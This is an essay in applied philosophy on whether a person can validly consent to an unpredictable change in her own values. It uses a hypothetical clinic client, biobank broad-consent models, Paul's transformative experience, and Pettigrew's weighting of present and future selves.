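# Consenting to a future change of values that cannot be predicted

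## Consent, value change and the blank cheque

Consent is an act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient's consent to an operation, for example, permits the surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be battery. In familiar cases like this one, the person who consents and the person who lives with the result care about much the same things. Consent to a change in what someone cares about is a harder case. A person may agree today to a therapy, a course of reflection or an alteration of the mind that will leave them with different values, and perhaps no one knows which. This is advance consent, given now to something that will happen later, when the person may no longer agree. Whether such consent can be valid, and who has the standing to judge the result, are questions for medical ethics, the theory of rational choice and the metaphysics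 of personal identity.

### What consent does

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. If the owner agrees, she temporarily waives her right that he not take it, which releases him from the corresponding obligation. Philosophers call this ability to alter rights and duties directly a normative power, and promising and commanding also use such powers. Renzo points out that taking the car might still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will struggle without it. Consent removes one complaint that the owner would have had but leaves the other reasons for and against the act unchanged. So valid consent to a change of values would show that the change does not wrong the person as a trespass, but not that it is good for them.

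Dougherty (2020) argues in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that people need the power to consent because they have two competing needs: protection from what others might do to them, and the ability to relax that protection when they want to deal with others. Too low a bar for valid consent leaves them without protection, while too high a bar prevents dealings they would have valued. Hurtig rejects this view in *Consent and Normativity*. He argues that there are reasons for and against an act before anyone consents to it, and that it is puzzling how consenting could add to them or subtract from them. He acknowledges that this is a minority position, and it would count against consent to a haircut as much as consent to new values. The difficulties specific to value change arise for people who accept the standard view.

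### Validity, scope and revocability

Consent is valid when it succeeds in releasing the other person from a duty. The usual conditions are competence, voluntariness and understanding, and Dougherty gives an example of each one failing. A physician gives a patient a sedative that dulls his concern about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation. An officer threatens a wrongly arrested protester with prison unless he joins a research study. A physician removes a man's prostate without telling him that this will make him sterile, and the man would have refused had he known. All three agreed, but none gave valid consent. Millum and Bromwich (2018) state in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that someone competent who agrees freely must still understand what they are authorising.

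How much people must understand to give valid consent is disputed. Dougherty distinguishes a rudimentary description of the act from its context, which includes its purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives. Complete knowledge is impossible, and some ignorance is compatible with valid consent. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 and disclosed every danger then known would breach no duty by omitting the dangers of radioactivity, whereas a researcher who omitted them in 2000 would. But disclosing as much as one can is not always enough. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped under rubble who gives a thumbs-up when a medic gestures that he could pull them free. They share no language, so the medic cannot explain that the move carries a 50 per cent risk of paralysis or that safer help is on its way. Dougherty judges that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee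 does not know of the main risk or the alternatives.

Valid consent also has a scope, which Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines as the range of actions that a person permits by giving it. Manson (2018), in an essay also called *The Scope of Consent*, compares consent to a request for five red apples, which any five red apples would satisfy but green ones would not. Someone who lends a camera need not know what pictures the borrower will take. How long consent lasts is harder to specify than which objects it covers. Manson imagines a man who asks for a kiss, hears an eager yes, runs out of the room and comes back twenty years later to claim it. A long programme of value change raises the same question of whether the consent still applies, because a yes given at the start has to cover procedures carried out years later, on someone whose priorities have already shifted.

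Consent given in very loose terms still has limits. In another of Dougherty's cases, Cameron agrees to let Taylor do something to them as a surprise. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain that this was not what they had in mind. Law and morality also limit what people can consent to. In *Consent*, Simmons (1998) observes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, even if the person agreed freely.

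The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts the sale of a car, where a signature is binding, with invasive medicine, where a doctor must normally stop if the patient has a change of mind. Participants in medical research may also withdraw at any point. The entry suggests that consent in medicine may give patients ongoing control as well as the power to authorise treatment at the start. A treatment that changes a person's values can weaken that control, because it may remove the wish to stop even though the person still has the right to.

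### Mara

Suppose that Mara, aged 40, cares most about her family, her faith and her music. A clinic offers her a long programme of reflection and cognitive improvement, after which she will have the values that her idealised self would choose. A person's idealised self is the version of them that would exist after specified improvements, such as full information or longer reflection. (Philosophers disagree about which improvements to include, and about whether a person has only one idealised self.) Nobody at the clinic can say what Mara's new values will be. She is competent, nobody is pressuring her, and the clinic has told her everything it knows.

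The clinic proposes a value change, which is a change in what Mara cares about for its own sake. Changes of belief and mood are different. Mara might learn that her son does better when she leaves him alone, and stop telephoning him every evening, but still care about him as much as before. She might be unable to face the piano all winter and play again in spring. Music mattered to her throughout, which is partly why the winter was miserable. After a value change, playing would no longer matter to her even when she was well informed and in good spirits. The same treatment can produce more than one of these effects. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024), an essay on psychedelic drugs in psychiatry, describes the profound changes of perception and mood that a session brings, and separately discusses its potential to shift a patient's values and personality.

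Her faith is harder to classify. If reflection convinces Mara that there is no God, her belief changes first, but her devotion was to God and can hardly continue as it was. The clinic could truthfully say that its programme corrects factual errors, and she could still lose one of the three things she cares about most. Anyone who asks for consent to "better information" alone may therefore also be asking for consent to a change of values.

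Whether Mara consents is also a separate question from whether she can predict the result, wants it, or will later be glad of it.

Consent can be valid even when the person giving it wrongly predicts what will happen. Dougherty describes a patient who has been told to expect a biopsy but wrongly insists that the doctor will only insert a camera. The patient then says he is happy to consent to either. His consent to the biopsy is valid because he can conceive of a biopsy and has permitted one. Nor does predicting something accurately amount to permitting it, since Mara may be quite sure that a persuasive sect would convert her and still not give it permission to try.

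Wanting something does not amount to consenting to it either. Mara may long to be free of her envy of better musicians, but a doctor who removed it without asking would normally still wrong her. A person can also consent to something without wanting it. Renzo notes that a car's owner may lend it to a friend to strengthen the friendship, without caring whether the friend drives it.

Manson describes someone who consents to casual sex and regrets it weeks later, because the other person took it for the start of a relationship and will not leave them alone. The regret is reasonable, but it does not undo the consent. If later regret cannot cancel consent that someone gave, it is hard to see how later approval could by itself supply consent that they never gave. Ratification, meaning approval by the self that results from a change, may have another kind of authority, but it comes too late to be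 the permission the clinic needed at the outset. The idealised self's choice is at most hypothetical consent, which a person would give under specified conditions but has not given.

### The argument against valid consent

With these distinctions in place, the case against Mara's consent runs as follows.

1. Valid consent requires understanding what one agrees to.
2. When what one agrees to is a value change, this includes understanding the resulting values.
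3. The resulting values cannot be predicted.
4. So the consent is not valid.

The closest published version concerns psychotherapy combined with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, cites clinical reports of rapid and robust shifts in patients' values, personality and beliefs. He borrows the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something they could not have known beforehand and changes their core preferences. His conclusion is more guarded than step (4). On his account, informed consent serves both to authorise an intervention and to help patients choose in line with their own values. He thinks better consent procedures might achieve the first aim but cannot achieve the second. Someone who accepts this view could grant that Mara can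 authorise the programme but deny that she can judge whether it is right for her.

Premise (1) is fairly uncontroversial, though much depends on what "understanding" covers. The clinic might liken Mara to the radium patient of 1900, since it has hidden nothing that anyone knows. But in 1900 neither party suspected that anything was missing, whereas Mara and the clinic both know that they lack the central fact, which makes it harder for the clinic to rely on her agreement. However, Dougherty holds that a person can sometimes take responsibility for a risk whose nature they do not grasp, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. For example, a patient can accept a large chance of minor side effects without understanding what they are. But losing her faith would be a catastrophe by Mara's present values and might be no loss at all by the values she ends up with. It is unclear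 whether she can take responsibility for a risk when its severity depends on which values she uses.

Premise (2) depends on the idea that a patient must understand whatever is material to the decision. Jacobs gives the gauge of a needle as an example of an immaterial fact and the risk of infertility as an example of a material one. Mara's future values seem material, because they are what the clinic is offering and they will govern how she treats her children and spends her days.

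Premise (3) holds in Mara's case by stipulation, but in real cases it is a matter of degree. The review *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* reports that unpredictable long-term changes in the person and their beliefs complicate disclosure. Even so, a therapist may be able to rule out some outcomes.

The step to (4) is less secure than it looks, because premise (3) is about prediction and premise (1) is about understanding. The patient who expected a camera had understanding without prediction. Mara can conceive of many sets of values, such as caring chiefly for strangers or for mathematics, and she might permit any outcome she can picture. Her permission would not cover values that nobody has yet conceived of, and the argument is strongest against consent to those.

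There are four main replies. Mara might give process consent, agreeing to a described procedure without knowing its outcome. She might rely on partial prediction, consenting because the clinic can tell her enough about the likely range of results. She might point to the approval of her later or idealised self, on the ground that this wiser judge will endorse what happened. Or she might keep a veto, the power to stop the change or reject its result based on the values she has now.

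### The dilemma

Without a veto, Mara signs a blank cheque. She consents to whatever values the programme produces and has no right to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists usually frown on such consent even between patient and doctor, and says delegation is much easier to accept when the patient can take back control on request. Mara could not take back control. Some outcomes, such as indifference to her own children, may be as far from what she had in mind as the punch was from Cameron's idea of a surprise. She would be entitled to complain about them but could not prevent them, and once changed she might see nothing to complain about. Her agreement may not be real consent, because it excludes no result and she cannot withdraw it.

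If Mara has a veto, she judges the result by the values she has at 40, which may be mistaken. Suppose she has always given too little weight to the suffering of people she will never meet, and that if she were better informed, she would spend her piano hours helping them instead. At 40, she sees that she would give up music, and refuses. She is most likely to use her veto where the new values differ most from the old, which is also where any serious mistake in the old values would show up. The programme could then change her only in ways she already approves of.

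The clinic still makes a choice if it accepts the four-step argument and sends Mara home. Dougherty argues that a refusal can have moral force under weaker conditions than consent requires: the refugee's thumbs-up does not entitle the medic to act, but a thumbs-down would make it harder for him to justify moving them. By the same reasoning, Mara's ignorance may undermine her consent but not her refusal. If the four-step argument is sound, she therefore keeps the values she has at 40, even if they are mistaken.

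## Agreeing to a process instead of an outcome

Premise (2) requires Mara to understand the values she will end up with. The clinic could reply that she only needs to understand what it will do to her, for what purpose, and with what safeguards. This would be process consent. Medical research already relies on something similar. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for future studies, many of which nobody has thought of when the donor gives a sample. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) lists developments that nobody anticipated, such as the value of sequencing the whole genome of every stored sample, and drug companies' investment in research that began with public money.

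### How biobanks ask

*Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) distinguishes specific, broad and blanket consent by how much research a single agreement covers. Other models differ in what the donor gives up, or in how researchers contact the donor again.

| Model | What the donor agrees to | When someone proposes a new study |
|---|---|---|
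| Specific consent | One described study | Researchers ask the donor again |
| Broad consent | Any study within stated limits | A committee checks that the study falls within the limits |
| Blanket consent | Any study at all | Researchers need no further permission |
| Open consent | Publication of the donor's data, with no promise of privacy | Anyone may use the data |
| Dynamic consent | Whatever the donor currently allows through an online account | Researchers can ask the donor, who can also change earlier answers |
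| Meta-consent | A rule for how researchers must ask in future | Researchers follow the rule the donor chose |

People who work with biobanks sometimes confuse broad consent with blanket consent. The informants in *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* all said that Malaysian biobanks used broad consent, but they described something closer to blanket consent. Unlike blanket consent, broad consent comes with conditions. According to *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems*, a research ethics committee or similar body must approve each new study, and participants must be able to withdraw at any time. In the European Union, researchers cannot rely on blanket consent to use health data and must specify the areas of research and the types of question, according to Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health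 Record Research*.

Even blanket consent has a limit, because codes of research ethics since 1947 have let participants withdraw. Open consent is closer to unlimited. The Personal Genome Project, which began at Harvard, asks volunteers to let it publish their genetic data, and nobody can retrieve data that strangers have already copied.

Dynamic consent and meta-consent give the donor more say after the first agreement. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) proposed a digital interface through which researchers and participants would stay in touch. Under meta-consent, a donor might require a separate request for every study that uses her hospital records, and refuse all commercial research. Ploug and Holm favour this model partly because people who receive too many requests may start answering out of habit. But *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports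 Neil Manson's criticism that choosing how to be asked does not tell anyone what the future uses will be. Similarly, if the clinic let Mara choose which kinds of change it must ask her about, she would have more control over the programme without knowing any more about the values it leads to.

### Whether such consent is informed

The usual complaint against broad consent is that donors cannot tell whether they would approve of a study without knowing what it will be about. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* says that donors who lack details of each use may be unable to make decisions that fit their values. The complaint is strongest against blanket consent, because a donor who agrees to "any research" has learned nothing about what will happen to the sample.

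*Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (Sheehan 2011) defends broad consent against this complaint. It argues that people often delegate decisions without losing any autonomy, an argument Sheehan and colleagues later restated. Someone who asks a friend to order for her at a restaurant does not need to know which dish will arrive, but she does need to know how the friend will choose, what the choice is meant to achieve and what sort of considerations will guide it. Sheehan and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that only specific consent can be fully informed, because consent to delegate requires different information. A biobank can provide that information by telling donors what the collection is for, who governs it and which uses are ruled out.

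If this is right, premise (2) is false as a general rule, since a person can authorise a choice without understanding what the chooser will pick. But the defence works much better for broad consent than for blanket consent, because a donor who lets a delegate do anything, for any reason, has nothing to be informed about.

Manson and Onora O'Neill reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). In their view, consent waives norms that would otherwise forbid an act, such as the norms against cutting people or disclosing their secrets. Any act can be described in ever greater detail, so consent can never be fully specific. A person needs to know only enough to understand which norms she is waiving and for what purpose. A blood donor can waive the norms against drawing and studying her blood without seeing a list of the studies. She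 has not waived the norm against passing her name to an insurer, so the biobank still may not do that.

In Mara's case, this account replaces premise (2) with a weaker requirement. She would have to know that she was setting aside the norm against altering what she cares about, and that she might lose her faith or her love of her family, but she would not have to know what her future values would be. Manson and O'Neill point out that people consent to an act under a description, and may not consent to the same act under another. If Mara agrees to "improve her reasoning", she has not agreed to lose her faith, even if one process would do both.

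Defenders of broad consent also appeal to liberty. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports the argument that, because nobody has to take part in research, it is paternalistic to forbid a form of consent that some people find acceptable. It also suggests that regularly informing the public about current research and letting participants withdraw might address the concerns about information and control. How much either remedy could help Mara depends on whether she would still be able to use it.

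### What donors prefer

Surveys show no settled preference among donors. In *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, Howe, Chadwick and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK about sharing anonymised study data with other researchers. Most respondents belonged to one of two long-running health studies. Of the 1,510 who answered the question about consent, 39.0 per cent wanted to consent once and 41.7 per cent wanted to be asked each time. The answers date from 2019 and 2020, and only 16.4 per cent of the people invited responded.

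Broad consent was more popular in Switzerland, where Bühler, Frahsa and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,349 adults for *Willingness to participate in a personalized health cohort*. General consent (another name for broad consent) was preferred by 44 per cent, specific consent by 30 per cent and dynamic consent by 21 per cent. Only 43 per cent were familiar with biobanks, so some of the others were choosing terms for something they had only just heard of. In Latvia, 62.2 per cent of respondents to a 2019 survey wanted specific consent and 27.4 per cent broad consent, according to *Awareness, Attitudes and Willingness to Donate Biological Samples to a Biobank*. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* found that preferences also differed within one Yoruba community in Nigeria, where adults mostly favoured blanket or broad consent, while young people wanted researchers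 to ask again.

The Danish study by Ploug and Holm is more useful for Mara's case because its respondents could give different answers for different kinds of research. The researchers invited 1,000 people to record their choices in a phone app, and 221 did. For public research, 45.2 per cent gave blanket consent. For private commercial research, only 15.4 per cent did, and 62.0 per cent wanted to be asked about every project. The studies were equally unknown in both cases, but they differed in who would run them and why, which is the kind of information Sheehan thinks a person needs in order to delegate.

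People's actual choices may be better evidence than their survey answers. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports that 23.5 per cent of participants in an Australian genetic screening project set detailed preferences for future research when given the option. The rest may have been content with broad terms or just skipped an optional page. Some participants changed their settings up to three years later. *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data* cites a larger shift at a biobank in the United States. Since enrolling, 40 per cent of the participants in one study there had changed their minds about whether relatives should have access to their samples after their death.

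This shows that an agreement may outlast the preferences behind it. In Europe, broad consent can run for up to 30 years, and *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* notes that laws and research values may change radically in that time. Popularity doesn't settle whether broad consent is valid, because a popular form of consent could still be uninformed.

### Slavery and other limits

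Some agreements might be invalid however good the process behind them. The standard example is the slavery contract. *Consentability, Autonomy, and Self-Actualization* (Witmer-Rich, 2020) quotes John Stuart Mill's argument against such contracts from *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought we should leave people's voluntary choices alone out of concern for their liberty, but that someone who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

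Joel Feinberg disagreed in *Harm to Self* (1986). He thought a person has authority over his own life much as a state has authority over its territory, and that this authority does not depend on whether using it benefits him. A state can give up part of its sovereignty without contradiction, and rational people often trade a lot of freedom for other things, including contentment. Feinberg therefore saw no paradox in a free person choosing to become less free. He allowed that courts might refuse to enforce slavery contracts on practical grounds, because they could not reliably tell which were voluntary.

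Mill's argument against slavery contracts does not transfer easily to Mara. A slave keeps his values but can no longer act on them. After the programme, Mara could act as freely as before, and perhaps more effectively, but she might no longer care about the things she had wanted her freedom for. If a ban on slavery contracts protects only liberty, it does not apply to her agreement with the clinic. Feinberg's position supports her more directly, because it holds that her values are hers to risk, provided that she chooses voluntarily.

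In *Consentability* (2019), the law professor Nancy Kim offers a wider test for which acts a person can consent to at all, using cases such as elective amputation. As Witmer-Rich explains, Kim asks how far an act would limit the person's later capacity to think and act independently. She also proposes a Regret Principle, under which the state should step in to prevent the profound regret that comes with serious damage to future autonomy.

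Witmer-Rich objects that many worthwhile commitments close off options. A man who becomes a priest gives up marriage and fatherhood, and the sacrifice is part of what makes the choice meaningful. People can also regret a choice without their autonomy having been damaged. A lawyer may bitterly wish she had become a dentist, though her choice of career was entirely her own.

Mara's case raises a different problem for Kim's tests. They are meant to detect harms to the later self, but a thorough enough change of values might leave that self with no harm to report. Mara could come out of the programme thinking more clearly, with more options and no regrets, and still have lost everything she cared about at 40. The programme might pass both tests. That result could be right if her old values were mistaken, but the programme would also pass if they were not.

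Witmer-Rich prefers an idea he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives around goals they believe to be worthwhile. On this view, we should judge a decision by whether it is part of how a person develops her own values and lives by them. How the clinic works does matter under this test. Mara's decision might pass if she spends the programme weighing evidence and revising her own judgements, but it is less likely to if the clinic works out the answers and installs them.

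### From the donor to Mara

Biobank donors change their minds too. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a 25-year-old who gives a sample and lets researchers see all her future health records. Years later, those records include a mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection. She might now refuse if asked, but nobody asks, and she has probably forgotten that she can withdraw. Rothstein and colleagues would therefore limit access to a set period, such as five years, and have researchers ask again. This is a good remedy for the donor because the biobank did not cause her change of mind, so her new answer is as much her own as the old one.

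Reminders would not do the same for Mara, because the programme may have removed her wish to leave. If the clinic asked for her consent again halfway through, her answer would reflect values the clinic had helped to produce. Asking again may still be worthwhile, but it cannot be the independent check that it is for a donor.

The delegation argument is also weaker here. The friend in the restaurant picks a dish to suit the diner's tastes, and the diner can judge the choice when the food comes. The clinic would change the values by which Mara judges its choice, and it cannot give her all the information Sheehan asks for. It can describe its methods and say that it aims for the values her idealised self would choose, but it cannot say what considerations will guide that choice, because the programme may revise those too.

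Sheehan and colleagues give another reason why broad consent suits biobanks. They argue that because research is a shared enterprise that depends on expertise and exists to help future patients, researchers should set the terms and donors should be free to accept or refuse them. They contrast this with a sandwich shop, where customers choose the fillings because they are the authority on their own lunch. Mara's programme looks more like the sandwich shop, because it is for her benefit and concerns what she is to care about. The clinic's expertise in improving memory or reasoning does not make it an authority on that.

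That Mara cannot turn back is less damaging than it seems. Sheehan and colleagues point out that airline passengers cannot ordinarily withdraw their consent once the plane has begun to taxi, and nobody thinks that this makes the consent invalid. Passengers know where they are going, however. Marriage, which they also mention, is closer to Mara's case, since it is a commitment to an uncertain future and years with another person can change what someone cares about. But a bride has seen other marriages, and she can usually leave. (Whether someone can bar her own later withdrawal is a question that self-binding directives raise.)

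The analogy holds best for consent to the clinic's methods. Mara can permit described steps, such as exposure to evidence, structured argument or a drug that improves memory, and can forbid others, such as deception. If she agrees knowing that she may lose what she now loves, and she does, the clinic has not necessarily wronged her. A patient who accepts the risk of dying in an operation, and then dies, never consented to dying, but the surgeon did not wrong him by operating. Limits on methods also have the advantage of leaving the outcome open. Mara could instead limit the results, like the donor who excludes commercial research, and rule out any outcome in which she stops caring about her children. But she would then be using her present values to decide which changes are allowed, which is a partial veto.

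Mara could also use a committee like the biobank's, which Sheehan and colleagues want to stay guided by the original purpose of the collection. Her committee could hold the clinic to the terms she accepted at 40, even after she had stopped caring about them. It could check fairly easily whether anyone had deceived her. But if the terms say that the programme must improve her values, the committee would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and its members would have only their own values, or her old ones, to go by.

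## Whether unpredictable values defeat informed consent

A committee could examine Mara's new values, but Mara has to decide before they exist. The best-known reason for doubting that she can decide well comes from L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. Paul's conclusion is about rational choice, however, and extending it to consent requires a further premise.

### Paul's argument

Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, asks the reader to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals. The reader's friends have all become vampires and love their new lives, but they cannot explain to a human what makes those lives so good. A sensible person would want to compare the two lives before choosing, but nobody knows what it is like to be a vampire until they are one.

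Having a first child is Paul's main real-life example. People usually decide by imagining life with a child and asking whether they want it. But a large part of being a parent is the attachment to one particular child, and Paul thinks nobody can imagine this beforehand. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that choosing to stay childless because of how one pictures parenthood is no more rational than choosing to have a child because of how one pictures it.

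In general form, the argument has five steps.

1. In big personal decisions, people imagine what each option would be like for them, give each one a value, and choose the best.
2. Some experiences are so new that a person cannot know what they are like without having them.
3. So the person cannot give those options a value in this way.
4. The experience may also change the person's core preferences, and then it is unclear whether the old or the new preferences should count.
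5. So the person cannot choose rationally by this method.

Paul accepts that a person could decide in other ways, such as by ignoring what the experience would be like for them and going by how people in general respond to it. She finds this unsatisfying, because someone deciding about their own future normally cares what it will be like to live it.

Not knowing what an experience will be like (steps 2 and 3) is a different problem from not knowing what one will prefer afterwards (step 4), and either can occur without the other. Paul gives the example of a traveller in Thailand who must choose between pineapple and durian for breakfast. He has never tasted durian, which some people love and others find revolting, so he cannot choose by comparing how they taste. But eating it won't change what he cares about in life, and at worst he will dislike his breakfast.

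A person can also know what her new values would be and still have to decide which values to judge the change by. Villiger mentions patients whose treatment might restore the outlook they had before they became depressed. Suppose Mara had no religion until she was 25, and the clinic offered to give her back her earlier values. She would remember quite well what that life was like. She would still have to decide whether to judge the offer as the believer she is or as the unbeliever she would become.

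So better prediction would solve only part of Mara's problem. If the clinic gave her a complete list of her future values, she would know what she was choosing, but not whether to choose by her current values or her future ones.

### The missing premise

Paul's conclusion supports the four-step argument against Mara's consent only if valid consent requires being able to choose rationally, by comparing the possible outcomes with one's own values. Villiger states this assumption explicitly: whatever is essential to rational choice is also essential to informed consent.

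A person can generally give valid consent without being able to work out whether the choice is a good one. Jacobs describes a drunk man who bets his life savings on his first spin of a roulette wheel, and the casino may keep the money. He also imagines someone who pays $20 to roll a die, without knowing how many sides it has, for the chance of an unspecified surprise. This person cannot work out whether the bet is a good one, but he has agreed to it and has no complaint if he loses.

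The premise is more plausible in medicine, where doctors know much more than patients and have a duty to look after them. Jacobs thinks informed consent should help patients choose in line with their values, as well as authorise what the doctor does. The premise therefore matters more if the clinic owes Mara what a doctor owes a patient than if it is only selling her a service.

Villiger reports Paul's suggestion that if consent requires understanding one's preferences about the possible outcomes, two people might be unable to give valid consent to becoming parents. Most people would take this as a reason to reject that requirement. Villiger is unwilling to rely on common opinion, and argues that a patient can sometimes meet the requirement.

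### Whether other people's experience can help

Some of Paul's critics think she exaggerates how little people know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul replies that if the evidence is good enough, having a child would not be transformative for that person. This reply protects her argument but makes it apply to fewer people.

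In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine that everyone who looks inside a certain box has a good experience that nobody can describe. Looking is plainly rational. The same approach works when people rate an experience differently. If 80 out of 100 people rated it at +10 and the other 20 rated it at −5, its expected value would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 for someone with no reason to think themselves unusual.

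Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's ratings is no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. She also thinks that an authentic choice has to use values the person has assigned for themselves. Some evidence suggests that people share this concern. In experiments by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants chose between a partner who was a better match on paper and one with whom they had a better rapport. Most leaned towards the second, and they saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. But this is hardly an objection to consent, because a patient who follows the statistics against his instincts has still consented, even though Paul may find his choice inauthentic.

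Applying the statistics to oneself is harder. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided whether to have an epidural does not know that her chance is a half. Mara would be in a worse position, because perhaps nobody knows which of her characteristics affect the result. If she were the clinic's first client, there would be no statistics.

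Even perfect statistics would not solve the problem in step 4. People who look into the box judge it with much the same values as before, whereas vampires judge their lives with the values they gained by becoming vampires. Jacobs remarks that a regret rate of zero among vampires is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Similarly, if every former client of the clinic were delighted, Mara would learn that the programme produces people who like their new values, but not whether she has good reason to become one of them.

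She also could not assume that former clients had properly compared their two lives. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, raises the possibility that people lose knowledge when they change and can no longer recall what their earlier life was like. Someone who no longer cares for music may not remember what she has given up.

### Choosing for discovery, and aspiring

In Paul's own solution, a person asks whether they want to find out what life as a vampire is like and who they would become, rather than whether that life would be good. They know whether they want to find out, so they can choose rationally. Mara could therefore sign up out of curiosity about who she would turn out to be.

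The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to choosing out of curiosity. Curiosity seems a poor reason for a choice that affects other people, such as having a child. It also gives no guidance when both options are transformative, because the person would make a discovery either way. The philosopher Agnes Callard supports this second objection by arguing that if discovery is valuable for its own sake, nothing makes one discovery better than another. Both objections apply to Mara. Her son will have to live with whatever she discovers. Curiosity would also give her as much reason to join a persuasive sect as to join the clinic, so if it is her only reason, she really is signing a blank cheque.

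Callard's alternative is aspiration, which means working towards a value one only partly grasps. Someone who wants to appreciate wine begins without knowing what there is to appreciate. Callard says this person acts on a "proleptic" reason, a provisional one directed at something they do not yet fully understand. She thinks becoming a parent is less sudden than Paul makes it seem, because many people spend years thinking about it and learning what it involves.

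This would work well for some of the changes Mara might undergo. If she already suspects that she gives too little weight to strangers, she could spend time with people who work to help them and try to see what they see. She would understand her goal only roughly, but well enough to notice if she was moving away from it. However, the clinic's programme might lead to values that nobody has yet conceived of, and she cannot aspire to those. Aspiration also takes effort, so it fits a programme of reflection better than a drug that would change her values without effort on her part.

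Another proposal, from Ruth Chang, applies when a person's reasons favour neither option. Chang thinks that the person can then commit to one, and that this act of will gives them an additional reason to choose it. Mara could, in this sense, make herself someone for whom the programme is right. But the proposal applies only if her existing reasons favour neither option, and she has strong reasons to stay as she is. The idea that people can create reasons by an act of will is also controversial.

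### Weighing present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's account addresses the conflict between old and new preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group, each with their own values. The person gives each self a weight, adds up the selves' weighted scores for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

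Suppose, leaving past selves aside, that the options score as follows for Mara.

| | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the programme | 6 | 6 |
| Accept the programme | 3 | 9 |

If she refuses, her values stay the same, so both selves give the result 6. If she accepts, her present self thinks badly of the result and her changed self thinks very well of it. Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her future self. Then:

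- refusing scores 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
- accepting scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

Accepting wins only if 9 − 6*w* is greater than 6, so *w* must be less than one half. With a weight of 0.3 for the present self, accepting scores 7.2, and with a weight of 0.7 it scores 4.8. Mara could reach either answer without changing any scores in the table, so she needs a reason for the weight she chooses. If she uses her present values to choose it, she will tend to favour her present self.

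The calculation also assumes that both selves use the same scale. Perhaps the changed Mara gives higher scores, and her 9 represents the same satisfaction as the present Mara's 6. Accepting would then score 3*w* + 6(1 − *w*), which is less than 6 if the present self has any weight. If her 9 were instead worth 12 on the present scale, accepting would score more than 6 whenever *w* was below two thirds. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales, but whether it succeeds is an open question. Research on how people with disabilities rate their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult even for real people, who can be asked about their lives.

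The future score is another problem. If the weight of Mara's present self is 0.4, accepting wins only if her future self scores the programme above 8. Suppose the programme leads either to values that would score it 9 or to values that would score it 2. She should then accept only if the chance of the better result exceeds six in seven, or about 86 per cent. Pettigrew's method can handle such uncertainty because it weights possible future preferences by how likely they are, and people can estimate those likelihoods from what happened to others. But by stipulation, nobody can say what Mara's new values will be, let alone how probable each result is.

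Paul objects that the approach treats future selves as if they were other people. Crockett also likens future selves to other people, since in both cases someone has to compare the values of minds that have no access to each other. The approach has a further difficulty when the future self's values are the product being sold, because the clinic could raise Mara's future score by giving her undemanding values, such as a love of sitting quietly, and the higher sum would count as a success.

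### How well people foresee their own change

Evidence about ordinary life suggests that Mara will underestimate how much she will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked people how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the changes that 18-year-olds expected with those that 28-year-olds remembered. Young, middle-aged and older people all said they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from then on.

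In a smaller study of the effect, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

The main criticism is that most of the evidence compares one group's memories with another group's predictions, instead of following the same people for ten years. The gap would also appear if people predicted accurately but exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers compared their results with an American survey that had tested the same people twice, about a decade apart. The measured changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. This suggests that people underestimate how much their personality will change, but it does not show that they do the same for their values.

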